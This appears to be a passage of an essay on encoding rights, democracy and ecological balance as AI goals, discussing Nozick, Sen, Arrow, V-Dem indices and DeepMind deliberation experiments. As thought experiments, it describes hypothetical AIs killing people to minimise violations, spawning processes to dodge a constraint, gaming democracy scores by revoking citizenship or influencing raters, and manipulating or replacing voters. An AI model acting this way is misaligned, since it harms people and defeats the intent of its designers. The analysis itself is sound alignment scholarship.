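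For Nozick, rights are side constraints, meaning they limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces this to his view that people are separate. It can make sense for me to suffer now so that I suffer less later. But if one person suffers for the sake of five others, no larger being both suffers and gets the benefit. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". This seems a fair complaint, since the separateness of people could be a reason to give rights great weight without making them absolute. Nozick left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

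For a powerful AI, minimising rights violations would be as terrible a goal as minimising suffering. An AI that expected more than eight billion murders over the rest of history could reduce the total by painlessly killing the eight billion people alive now. An AI that only had to avoid violating rights itself would have no reason to do this. But it could meet that requirement by doing nothing, so it would also need a goal. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes combining a goal with rights as constraints. A robot's goal might be to keep a house clean, while the constraints stop it from harming visitors or damaging their property. Systems with very different goals could share the same constraints, which engineers could test more thoroughly than if they wrote new ones for each system.

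A constraint can limit an AI's actions without being part of the total it maximises. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the task as finding a policy that maximises utility among those that satisfy the constraints. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tested a separate constraint mechanism in simulated rescue missions with a rule against crossing hazards. The agent that used this mechanism while pursuing its assigned tasks never broke the rule and completed 81% of them, compared with 73% for an agent that ignored the rule. But it did better because crossing hazards hurt performance in the simulation. Respecting a right often makes a task harder, and it is often harder to tell in advance whether an action will violate a right than whether it will cross a hazard.

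### Penalties, priorities and thresholds

A programmer has to decide what the AI should do when it is uncertain whether an action would violate a right. One option is to give violations a large but finite penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. Killing then counts about 1,000 times as much as letting someone die, and a 1% risk of killing counts as much as letting ten people die. This handles everyday risks sensibly, but an AI that affects billions of people could often find benefits large enough to outweigh the penalty. If curing a headache were worth a millionth of a life, the AI could kill someone to cure slightly more than a billion headaches.

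Absolute priority avoids this. The AI gives each action two scores, one for the chance of violating a right and one for everything else, and looks at the second only to break ties in the first. As with leximin, no single number can represent this ranking when the chances vary continuously, and Markovian rewards cannot in general express it either. A more practical problem is that even the smallest difference in risk decides the choice. The AI would never drive anyone to hospital if it could stay parked, because it might hit a pedestrian. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) points out that almost any action might break a promise one has forgotten. If the priority applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

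The remaining option is a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 10% chance of violating a right. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith objected to this with a case in which two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Suppose you may shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately but not one who is unaware of the danger, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware. The chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the threshold forbids killing both with one bullet but allows killing them with two, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

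One reply applies the threshold separately to each person whose rights are at risk. Both skiers are then below 10%, however many bullets you use. But with a threshold of 0.1%, an AI could expose a million people to a 0.09% risk of death each, which would kill about 900 of them, but could not expose even one person to a 0.11% risk. Huemer makes a related point that if a court convicts 1,000 defendants who are each 99% likely to be guilty, the chance that it punishes at least one innocent person is over 99.99%. A limit on the total risk over an AI's lifetime would prevent it from dividing risks into small pieces, but once it reached that limit, it could not even drive someone to hospital.

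The philosophers Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach suggest a more promising solution, which puts a cap on the benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, killing an innocent person costs 1,000 points, but saving lives can never earn more than 100. The AI will therefore never knowingly kill one person to save others, however many there are, but it can accept a risk of up to 10% if the benefit is large enough. This is an ordinary utility function. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100 × (1 − 2^(−n/1000)) points, so that the first 1,000 lives are worth 50. The table shows how many lives an action would have to save under each rule, if the AI could also do nothing at no risk:

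| Rule | Certain to kill someone | 5% risk | 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty worth 1,000 lives | More than 1,000 | More than 50 | 1 |
| Absolute priority | Never allowed | Never allowed | Never allowed |
| Threshold of 0.1% | Never allowed | Never allowed | 1 |
| Capped benefits | Never allowed | More than 1,000 | 1 |

The cap has a drawback. If the formula counts every life the AI has ever saved, and the AI has already saved 10,000, saving another 10,000 would add less than 0.1 points. The AI would let those 10,000 people die rather than accept a 0.01% risk of killing one person.

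All these rules also treat a risk as harmless if the harm never happens. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd and misses everyone may still have wronged the people in it. If so, whether an action violated a right depends partly on what could have happened, just as the fairness of a lottery for a kidney depends partly on who could have won.

### Turning duties into rankings

Capping the benefits solves the mafia case only if the AI's own killings subtract 1,000 points while killings by other people fall under the cap. Whether a utility function may draw this distinction is part of a larger debate about consequentialising, which means rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts about what to do. The philosopher James Dreier described the basic method, which is to count whatever is relevant about an action, according to the theory, among its consequences. If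 a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome. Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

In its most general form, the method ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This guarantees the correct verdicts wherever such a ranking exists, but building the ranking requires already knowing which acts are forbidden, so a programmer can't use it to find out which acts violate a right.

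Counting broken promises as bad outcomes doesn't fully explain when people should keep their promises. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one. The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking of outcomes, which can differ from person to person. Abe ranks the world in which he keeps his promise first, while a bystander may prefer the world with fewer broken promises. Portmore, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on consequentialising, defends this by saying that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Critics reply that the reason not to kill the sixth stranger should be the stranger's value, not a wish to avoid doing wrong oneself. The two sides explain differently why killing is wrong, but an AI with either motive would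 spare the stranger.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral views resist the whole programme. Brown takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds, the same for everyone, and that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. He proves that a moral view fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

- **The same worlds are right for every agent.** Side constraints break this condition. If you violate a right in one world and I violate one in another, I ought to choose the first and you ought to choose the second.
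- **Some option is always right.** A theory with several absolute rights breaks this condition if a person can end up in a situation where every option violates one of them.
- **If one world is right and another wrong in some choice, the second is never right when the first is available.** A rule that accepts any world with at least 80% of the greatest available well-being breaks this condition. When the options have 100, 80 and 120 units, the world with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. Replace the 120 with 60, and both are right.

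Brown's proof is a good answer to philosophers who think consequentialism can account for every moral theory, but it is less of an obstacle to a programmer. Brown accepts that agent-relative views can maximise a ranking of worlds seen from a particular person's position. He objects that many such rankings produce the same behaviour, so none of them is *the* good, but a programmer needs only one ranking that produces that behaviour. A utility function also gives the AI an option to choose when every option violates a right, which is arguably better than no guidance. The 80% rule is harder to express as a utility function, since whether a world is acceptable depends on the alternatives. The programmer would have to include the alternatives in the description of each outcome, as with the guest who politely avoids the largest slice of cake.

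### What counts as the AI's own act?

An agent-relative utility function must be able to refer to the agent. Philosophers do this with centred worlds, which are pairs of a possible world and an individual in it. "I have a beard" is true of some pairs and false of others, even within the same world. A utility function over centred worlds can give a low score to "I kill someone" without giving the same score to "someone kills someone". *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that moral theories in general, consequentialist or not, get their constraints from this first-person way of assessing the world.

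The word "I" is usually clear when it refers to a person, but an AI might run as thousands of copies, write its own successor or hire a person online. If its code defined "I" as one running process, the AI could satisfy the constraint by starting another process to do the killing. If the code defined "I" as everything the AI influenced, the five murders it failed to prevent might count as its own, and it would be back to minimising violations. Two copies with identical code would also have different goals, since each would rather the other violated a right than do so itself.

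The pointer may also have to pick out a time. If the AI expects to kill five people tomorrow unless it kills one today, a penalty for all its own killings would lead it to kill the one today. Many people think this would still be wrong, and a constraint forbidding it would have to give special weight to what the AI does now.

The programmer must also define what counts as doing something. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for an AI with strict moral duties. Under one of its articles, agents may not violate a constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others, so Nozick's idea can be stated in one English sentence. But the constitution also distinguishes intended from foreseen harm, and refers to further distinctions between omitting, enabling, redirecting and accelerating. The programmer would have to define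 all of these distinctions, and philosophers still disagree about most of them.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

People's exercise of their rights can conflict even when nobody wants to kill anyone. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) started from the idea that some choices should be a person's own, such as whether to have pink or white walls. He showed that giving even two people one such choice each can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares.

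His best-known example concerns a prude, a lewd person and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads it, the lewd person does, or nobody does. The prude would prefer nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd person to it. The lewd person would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of the prude reading it even more.

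| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. Three comparisons follow:

1. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude decides. Nobody reading it therefore ranks above the prude reading it.
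2. If the choice is between the lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd decides. The lewd reading it therefore ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it. If society respects unanimous preferences, the prude reading it therefore ranks above the lewd reading it.

Together, these rank nobody reading the book above the prude reading it, the prude reading it above the lewd reading it, and the lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Every option ranks below another, so none is best, and no utility function can represent this circular ranking.

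*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) constructs a similar case with two people who rate an AI's answers. It also notes that Sen's proof doesn't require a transitive ranking, only that some option is best. A different account of freedom may not avoid the paradox either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that Pettit's account, on which the slave of a kind master is unfree, leads to a version of it.

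One reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences. If the prude's and the lewd's preferences about each other's reading don't count, the third comparison disappears and the lewd reads the book. This seems reasonable for reading, but people also have preferences about whether others go hungry. Nobody would want an AI to ignore all of those, so the programmer would need a rule for distinguishing concern from meddling.

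Another reply is that the two could make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses Sen's claim that it would be illiberal for the prude to read the book because both prefer this to the lewd reading it. If they freely agreed to it, the prude would still be exercising his right. But the deal might not last, because once the lewd has promised not to read the book, the prude would rather not read it either. Enforcing the agreement would mean checking that he read it.

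Nozick replied that rights settle who may do what and don't rank outcomes. The outcome is whatever results from people's choices. Later theorists made this precise by describing rights as the permitted moves in a game. Suppose a library will lend the book only once and offers it to the prude first. If he declines, the lewd will borrow it, so the prude reads it to prevent that. If the library offers it to the lewd first, the lewd knows that the prude would decline, so he reads it himself. Nobody forces anyone to do anything in either game, and neither requires a ranking of all three options.

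This is probably the best reply for a programmer. The AI's utility function can penalise interference with people's permitted moves without specifying who should read the book, so no circle arises. But the AI could still control a great deal while respecting everyone's rights. The two games have different results, so an AI that decided whom to ask first would also decide who read the book.

### Written lists and courts

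One large advantage of rights over happiness is that people have already written them down. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, has thirty articles, and treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights turn many of the same rights into law. Judges have spent decades applying these rights to particular cases, deciding what counts as torture or an unfair trial and publishing their reasons, whereas no court rules on whether someone is happy.

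Some of these decisions concern Nozick's question. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), German police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they hoped to find a missing boy alive. They didn't know that the boy was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police had violated the kidnapper's rights, and that the ban on such treatment has no exception for saving a life. Other rights in the Convention can be limited. A government may restrict privacy, for example, when this is "necessary in a democratic society", so judges weigh the right against other interests. A programmer can therefore learn from the law which rights to code as constraints and which to code as heavy penalties for violating them.

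A list of human rights also lets a programmer rule out some of the worst ways of producing happiness without defining happiness. Putting electrodes in people's brains without their consent would violate their rights whether or not they enjoyed the result. But human rights law mostly limits what governments may do, and courts usually judge an action after it has happened. An AI would have to judge its own actions in advance, including some that no court has considered. It might also persuade people to consent to the electrodes, so the programmer would need to know what makes consent valid.

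Some of the rights on the lists require action instead of limiting it. The Universal Declaration includes rights to education and to an adequate standard of living, which an AI can't fulfil by leaving people alone. Somebody has to provide teachers, food and housing, decide how much is adequate, and decide who comes first when there isn't enough for everyone.

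## Democracy as a measure and as a procedure

In a democracy, voters and the people they elect decide how to share out scarce teachers and housing. A programmer who cares about democracy might want an AI to maximize it, which requires a way to measure it. Or the programmer might want the AI to leave decisions to the voters, whatever they decide.

### Scoring a country from 0 to 1

The most detailed measurements of democracy come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, find no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They distinguish seven principles, and V-Dem has an index for five of them: regular elections, protection of individuals and minorities, direct participation, reasoned debate, and equal political influence. The other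 two are that a majority should be able to carry out its will and that it should not disregard minorities. V-Dem measures only some aspects of these two because the researchers found no defensible way to measure them fully.

The index of electoral democracy has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, explain that suffrage and elected officials are matters of fact, while each of the other three combines six to nine indicators that experts score. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator for a country, according to V-Dem. A statistical model allows for some experts being harsher than others and gives less weight to those whose ratings run against everyone else's.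 The final score is

½ × (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4).

The first half multiplies the components because each seems necessary. If elections are fraudulent, it hardly matters that every adult can vote. The second half averages them because one can partly make up for another. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but they could protest and read independent newspapers, so Switzerland was less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini. The table compares the two halves for four imaginary countries:

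| Country | Average only | Product only | V-Dem's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on four components, no suffrage | 0.79 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 on four components, no clean elections | 0.68 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 on everything | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 on everything | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

By the average, the country without suffrage is the most democratic of the four. By the product, it ties for last place. V-Dem's formula puts it second. Coppedge and colleagues gave the two halves equal weight because they had no strong reason to prefer either. They also had to choose a number for the other four indices, which combine the electoral score P with a score H for the additional principle:

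¼ × P^1.585 + ¼ × H + ½ × P^1.585 × H.

They picked the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect H would get exactly 0.5.

These choices make little difference to research. Coppedge and colleagues report that the electoral index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including the pure average and the pure product, because countries that do well on one component mostly do well on the others. But a powerful AI could create countries unlike any that now exist, and the formulas would give very different scores to a country that scores perfectly on every component except suffrage.

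### Has democracy declined?

Political scientists who use different indicators disagree even about the direction of recent change in democracy. In 2024, Little and Meng pointed out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the evidence for a worldwide decline came mostly from expert ratings. V-Dem, for example, asks its experts whether an election was free and fair, and the highest rating allows for irregularities that were "largely unintentional". Well-informed people can disagree about what that covers, so Little and Meng looked at facts that take less judgment to establish.

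They found little sign of a decline. Governing parties lost elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases, tried to evade it in 60 and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An index of about a dozen such facts, mostly about elections and limits on leaders, was near its all-time high in 2020, while the expert ratings had declined modestly.

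Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference. Experts who constantly read about threats to democracy may have become stricter, or leaders may have turned to methods that are harder to observe, such as pressuring the media without closing newspapers. Little and Meng think expert bias probably explains at least part of the difference, but they can't rule out a decline that only human judgment can detect.

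Knutsen and colleagues, who work with V-Dem, reply that the two indices measure different things. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral index, the correlation between them is only 0.16. A measure that concentrates on elections may hardly change when leaders weaken courts and the press but still hold elections. Recording facts also involves judgment, and Little and Meng themselves mention elections where it is hard to say whether the winner was the governing party's candidate. But Knutsen and colleagues accept that V-Dem's statistical model would probably miss the change if all of a country's experts became stricter at once. The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that the dispute rests on the wrong idea of objectivity for a concept like democracy, and proposes another that she calls coherence objectivity.

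Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about the global state of democracy biases experts' ratings of their own country. They surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the global trend first, and the rest answered one about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), the first group rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thinking about global democracy first did, however, lower experts' ratings of their country's restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63.

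This is evidence against a strong bias, but the test was mild. A single question can't reproduce the effect of years of alarming news, and most of the experts were pessimistic before they saw it. The confidence interval also includes a drop of 0.11. The factual indicators and the ratings may therefore accurately describe different parts of democracy, and an AI would need to know which parts the programmer meant.

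Measuring democracy worldwide also requires choosing whether to count countries or people. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. The report also tracks liberal democracy, which combines elections with protection of individuals and minorities. If every country counts equally, liberal democracy is back to its 1995 level. It is back to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, and at its lowest in more than fifty years if they are weighted by the size of their economies.

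Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators added a commentary to the same report, calling some of its conclusions overstated. From 2024 to 2025, the average score for liberal democracy fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The main exception was the United States, which fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The investigators prefer to weight countries equally, so that a few very large ones don't drive the trend. For a researcher this is a choice of emphasis, but for an AI it would affect which countries the AI focused on. An AI that weighted by population would concentrate on India and China, whereas equal weighting would make Timor-Leste matter as much as either.

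### A perfect score without self-government

An AI that maximised the electoral index could start by exploiting its definitions. Suffrage is the share of adult *citizens* who have the legal right to vote, so a country that denies the vote to a tenth of its citizens could reach 100% by taking away those people's citizenship. A maximin score that counts only the living rises in a similar way when the worst-off person dies. If the goal were the average over countries, the AI could split the most democratic ones into hundreds of tiny states. If it were the average over people, the AI could encourage births in Denmark and discourage them in China.

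Purely factual indicators would be even easier to exploit. Little and Meng's index gives a country a better score if the governing party lost the last election, so an AI could raise the score by arranging for governing parties to lose, whatever voters thought of them. (Little and Meng use the index only to summarise global trends and do not recommend it for scoring individual countries.) Experts would notice this. But if the goal is a high score from experts, influencing V-Dem's 4,200 experts may be easier than reforming 179 countries. That would be close to wireheading, because the AI would control the score without making the countries more democratic.

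Even honest and well-informed experts might give a perfect democracy score to a world in which people don't govern themselves. Suppose every adult can vote, officials count the votes correctly, the press is free, and elected politicians hold every office. Everyone also gets political advice from the same AI, which knows what argument will persuade each of them. The AI could decide every election without censoring anyone or losing any ballots. Or it could leave the voters alone and make all the important decisions itself, so that parliament debated only trivial matters. V-Dem's researchers designed their questions to catch human governments that undermine democracy. They could add questions about new methods, but only after someone had thought of those methods.

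The index has an advantage over total happiness, because it can't go above 1. Once every country had a perfect score, the AI could gain only greater certainty that the scores would stay there. A cap also fits what people want from democracy better than an unlimited total would, since hardly anyone thinks a country that holds a thousand referendums a year is a hundred times as democratic as one that holds ten.

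### Three voters going round in a circle

The programmer could avoid measuring democracy by having the AI do what the voters want. But a group may not want anything in the sense that a utility function requires. Suppose a town can afford a library, a park or a pool, and its three voters rank them as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Park | Pool |
| Bob | Park | Pool | Library |
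| Cara | Pool | Library | Park |

Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, Ann and Bob prefer the park to the pool, and Bob and Cara prefer the pool to the library. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They needn't be common. If each of three voters independently had an equal chance of holding any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle.

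When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting also decides the result. If the town first chooses between the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. If it starts with the pool and the library, the pool wins and then loses to the park. An AI that only scheduled the votes could therefore determine which project the town chose.

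Kenneth Arrow, the economist who valued menus by averaging over possible preferences, showed in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the whole group, and asked for five things:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's ranking is also complete and transitive.
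- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

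Real voting systems give up at least one of these conditions. Voting on one pair at a time gives up collective rationality, as the town example shows. Most elections give up independence. With three candidates, the Borda count gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins by 7 points to 6 for A. If the last two voters then move C below A, A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

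Some groups don't need a rule that works for every combination of rankings. If everyone has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. The middle voter's favourite beats every other rate. Voters could also score the options instead of ranking them, which Arrow's framework doesn't cover. Adding up the scores can't produce a cycle, but it brings back the question of whether one person's score of six means the same as another's.

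Arrow's theorem is a serious obstacle to writing "the will of the people" as a utility function that ranks all possible worlds, but much less of one to democracy. The town only has to choose one building, and its citizens might well accept a fixed order of voting or drawing lots among the three. They would be following an agreed procedure, which need not reveal what the group "really" prefers.

### An election that nobody holds

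If a procedure matters only because it reveals what people would choose, a good enough prediction could replace it. An AI that could correctly predict every vote, including how each person would have responded to the campaign, could cancel the election and put the predicted winner in office. The same person would govern and pass the same laws as if the election had been held. A utility function that depended only on the results would give both worlds the same score.

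Yet most people would say that the country was no longer a democracy. The AI makes the decision instead of the citizens, and its choice happens to match theirs. They have no way to remove the AI if its predictions get worse or it stops acting on them. They depend on its goodwill, like the slave with the kind master, and without real votes they couldn't check whether it was right. If this is correct, the value of voting is at least partly procedural, and a program has to take into account how a government came to power as well as which government it is.

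Someone who values democracy only for its results can reply that nothing important would be missing. Cancelling the election would still do harm if it reduced people's trust or led them to stop following politics, but these are results too, and an AI might be able to prevent them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the two best-known arguments that democracy produces better results. One is that people know what is good for them. This is no reason to hold an election if an AI knows it just as well.

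The other argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose the correct one of two options, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters seldom meet the assumptions, that the theorem applies to a panel of experts too, and that it requires a correct answer to exist. An AI could also destroy the voters' independence. If all 101 people follow the same AI's advice, their vote is no more reliable than the AI. These arguments give a programmer good reasons to consult people, but not to leave the final decision to them.

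### Can an AI want others to decide?

A utility function can give a high score to worlds in which people made the decisions in free elections and a low score to worlds in which the AI predicted or manipulated those decisions, just as it can take past thefts into account.

Democracy then looks easier to load than happiness, because the programmer doesn't have to decide what the voters should choose, such as a good tax rate or a just pension. The central step is also unusually easy to code, since a computer can count votes and compare totals without learning anything about human nature. Perhaps no other ideal on Bostrom's list has a part that is already an exact procedure.

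The programmer still has to decide who may vote and on what, who writes the options, and how large a majority is needed. The voters can't settle all of this themselves, because that vote would need rules too. Steingrüber and Baum raise the same problem about justification. Any procedure that people would recognise as democratic rests on assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and someone who rejects one of them can also reject the result.

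Defining how much influence the AI may have is even harder. If a voter asks it what a proposed law would do, any answer may change their vote, and so may a refusal to answer. Forbidding all influence would make the AI useless to voters, so the programmer needs to distinguish informing people from steering them. One possible test is whether people would still approve of how the AI influenced them if they knew all about it. But this is another modal feature, and a persuasive AI might win that approval too.

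Maximising the amount of democratic decision-making would also be a mistake. Suppose 60% of voters choose, in a fair referendum, to replace elections with a hereditary monarch. An AI designed to maximise the number of free elections over the next century would annul the result or talk people out of it beforehand. An AI that only had to respect each decision would help to install the monarch, and future generations would have no vote. Democratic countries disagree about whether a majority may abolish democracy, and some have constitutions that forbid it. The programmer would have to take a side, so at least one question couldn't be left to the voters.

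A safer approach is to treat democracy as a side constraint, like a right, so that the AI would not interfere with elections or act against their results. The AI would then have no incentive to increase the number of elections or to protect democracy by force. This approach still requires a definition of interference, and the AI might do nothing if human politicians cancelled the next election.

### A rule that won votes, and statements written for groups

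Two experiments by researchers at DeepMind and their colleagues used people's choices to train AI systems without specifying what people should choose. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the others received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 each. The players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided among them according to a rule. They tried two rules and then voted for one.

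The researchers compared the AI's rule with three that people had designed. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while the other three have 2 each and put in everything. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the three human rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins a player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
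| In proportion to the fraction of their coins a player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

To design a fourth rule, Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The resulting rule was closest to the third, but it gave players almost nothing back unless they put in about half their coins. When real people voted, it won a majority against each of the other three.

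The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular rule even if nobody tells it what is fair. But its goal was to win votes, which is also the goal of a demagogue. In this small game, the AI could win only by dividing coins in a way people liked. An AI that could also talk to the voters might win more easily by changing what they liked.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) studied a procedure closer to ordinary politics in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select one. The members then criticised the selected statement, and the AI revised it.

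The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members also tended to agree more after the discussion than before. The successful statements included dissenters' views while still following the majority. DeepMind built the language model in 2022, so the narrow margin over human mediators does not show what AI can do now.

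In both experiments, the AI counted predicted votes, as in the election that nobody holds, but it used them only to prepare a proposal that real people could then reject or criticise. Predicting votes need not be undemocratic if the prediction doesn't decide the outcome. But agreement alone is a poor goal, because an AI could increase it with vague statements or by wearing down the minority. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) include AI mediation among AI's possible contributions to democracy, but argue that it helps only if the procedure is inclusive, transparent, open to challenge and connected to actual institutions. The groups in the experiments had no power to pass a law.

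### Should the public decide how AI behaves?

These methods suggest that the public could also decide which values an AI should follow. Steingrüber and Baum compare this democratic approach with leaving the choice to ethics experts. They point out that training an AI on many people's judgments puts values into it but does not make the choice of those values democratic, since a company can select whose judgments to use.

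Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for the democratic approach concerns coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its owner because its designers think eating meat is wrong. Reasonable people disagree about this, so the designers can't justify the refusal by proving they are right. Giving everyone affected a say in the rules might justify it politically.

The argument has several weak points. If the owner can easily buy meat in a shop or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced them, so society could avoid the problem by ensuring that people can choose between AIs with different values. Experts might also have their own justification, such as a method that scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by each theory's plausibility. And people who disagree deeply may be able to agree only on rules too weak to govern an AI.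 Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public participation may work best, along with safeguards against monopolies. This seems reasonable for the assistants people use today. But if a single superintelligent AI controlled most of the economy, its owner would have no alternative, and the argument from coercion would be much stronger.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that the public may choose badly. In some places, people regard bribery as an ordinary way to get things done, so an AI that followed local preferences might help them bribe officials. They argue that a fair negotiation does not solve this, because people with bad values may use it to endorse those values. They want AI to aim at competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the majority prefers. People could still choose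 freely among values that respect these limits.

The objection is sound, since a majority can vote to persecute a minority, and counting the votes correctly would not make this just. But Kazeev and Phan's limits don't avoid politics either. Someone has to choose the limits, legislatures make the laws, and majorities usually elect the legislatures. Where a law forces an AI to assert falsehoods, lawfulness conflicts with honesty, and Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers must obey or leave the market. Most democracies handle unjust majorities with constitutional rights and courts, and a programmer could similarly let people vote only on options that violate nobody's rights.

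The investment game shows why a minority might need such protection more in a world with powerful AI. The three poorer players could vote for a rule that gives the rich player nothing. If the rich player still put in 5 coins, each poorer player would get about 5.9 coins instead of 5.0. But a rich player who got nothing back would presumably stop contributing, and the fund would pay each poorer player only 3.2. The majority therefore has a selfish reason to treat the minority decently, because it needs the minority's contribution. If AI did nearly all the work, this reason would disappear, and the minority would have to rely on the majority's sense of justice or on limits that no vote could remove.

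## Ecological balance as stability, diversity and safe limits

A programmer who cares about nature may not want to leave its future to elections, because forests, rivers and fish cannot vote. Ecological balance is the environmental ideal on Bostrom's list. However, a balance of nature may not exist, and if it doesn't, an AI with the goal of preserving it would have nothing to preserve. Happiness certainly exists, even though people disagree about how to define it.

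Simberloff (2014), in *The “Balance of Nature”*, traces the idea of a natural balance to the ancient Greeks. Herodotus asked how animals kept up their numbers when some species ate others, and answered that the gods had made predators breed more slowly than their prey. Fossils of unknown species later troubled people who thought God had designed the balance, since extinction suggested a mistake. Darwin replaced God with natural selection but still pictured nature as a closely connected whole. His contemporary Alfred Russel Wallace was perhaps the first to doubt that there was any balance. Around 1855 he noted that locusts devastate vast regions and that one species often exterminates another, and asked what it could mean to call nature balanced when this happened.

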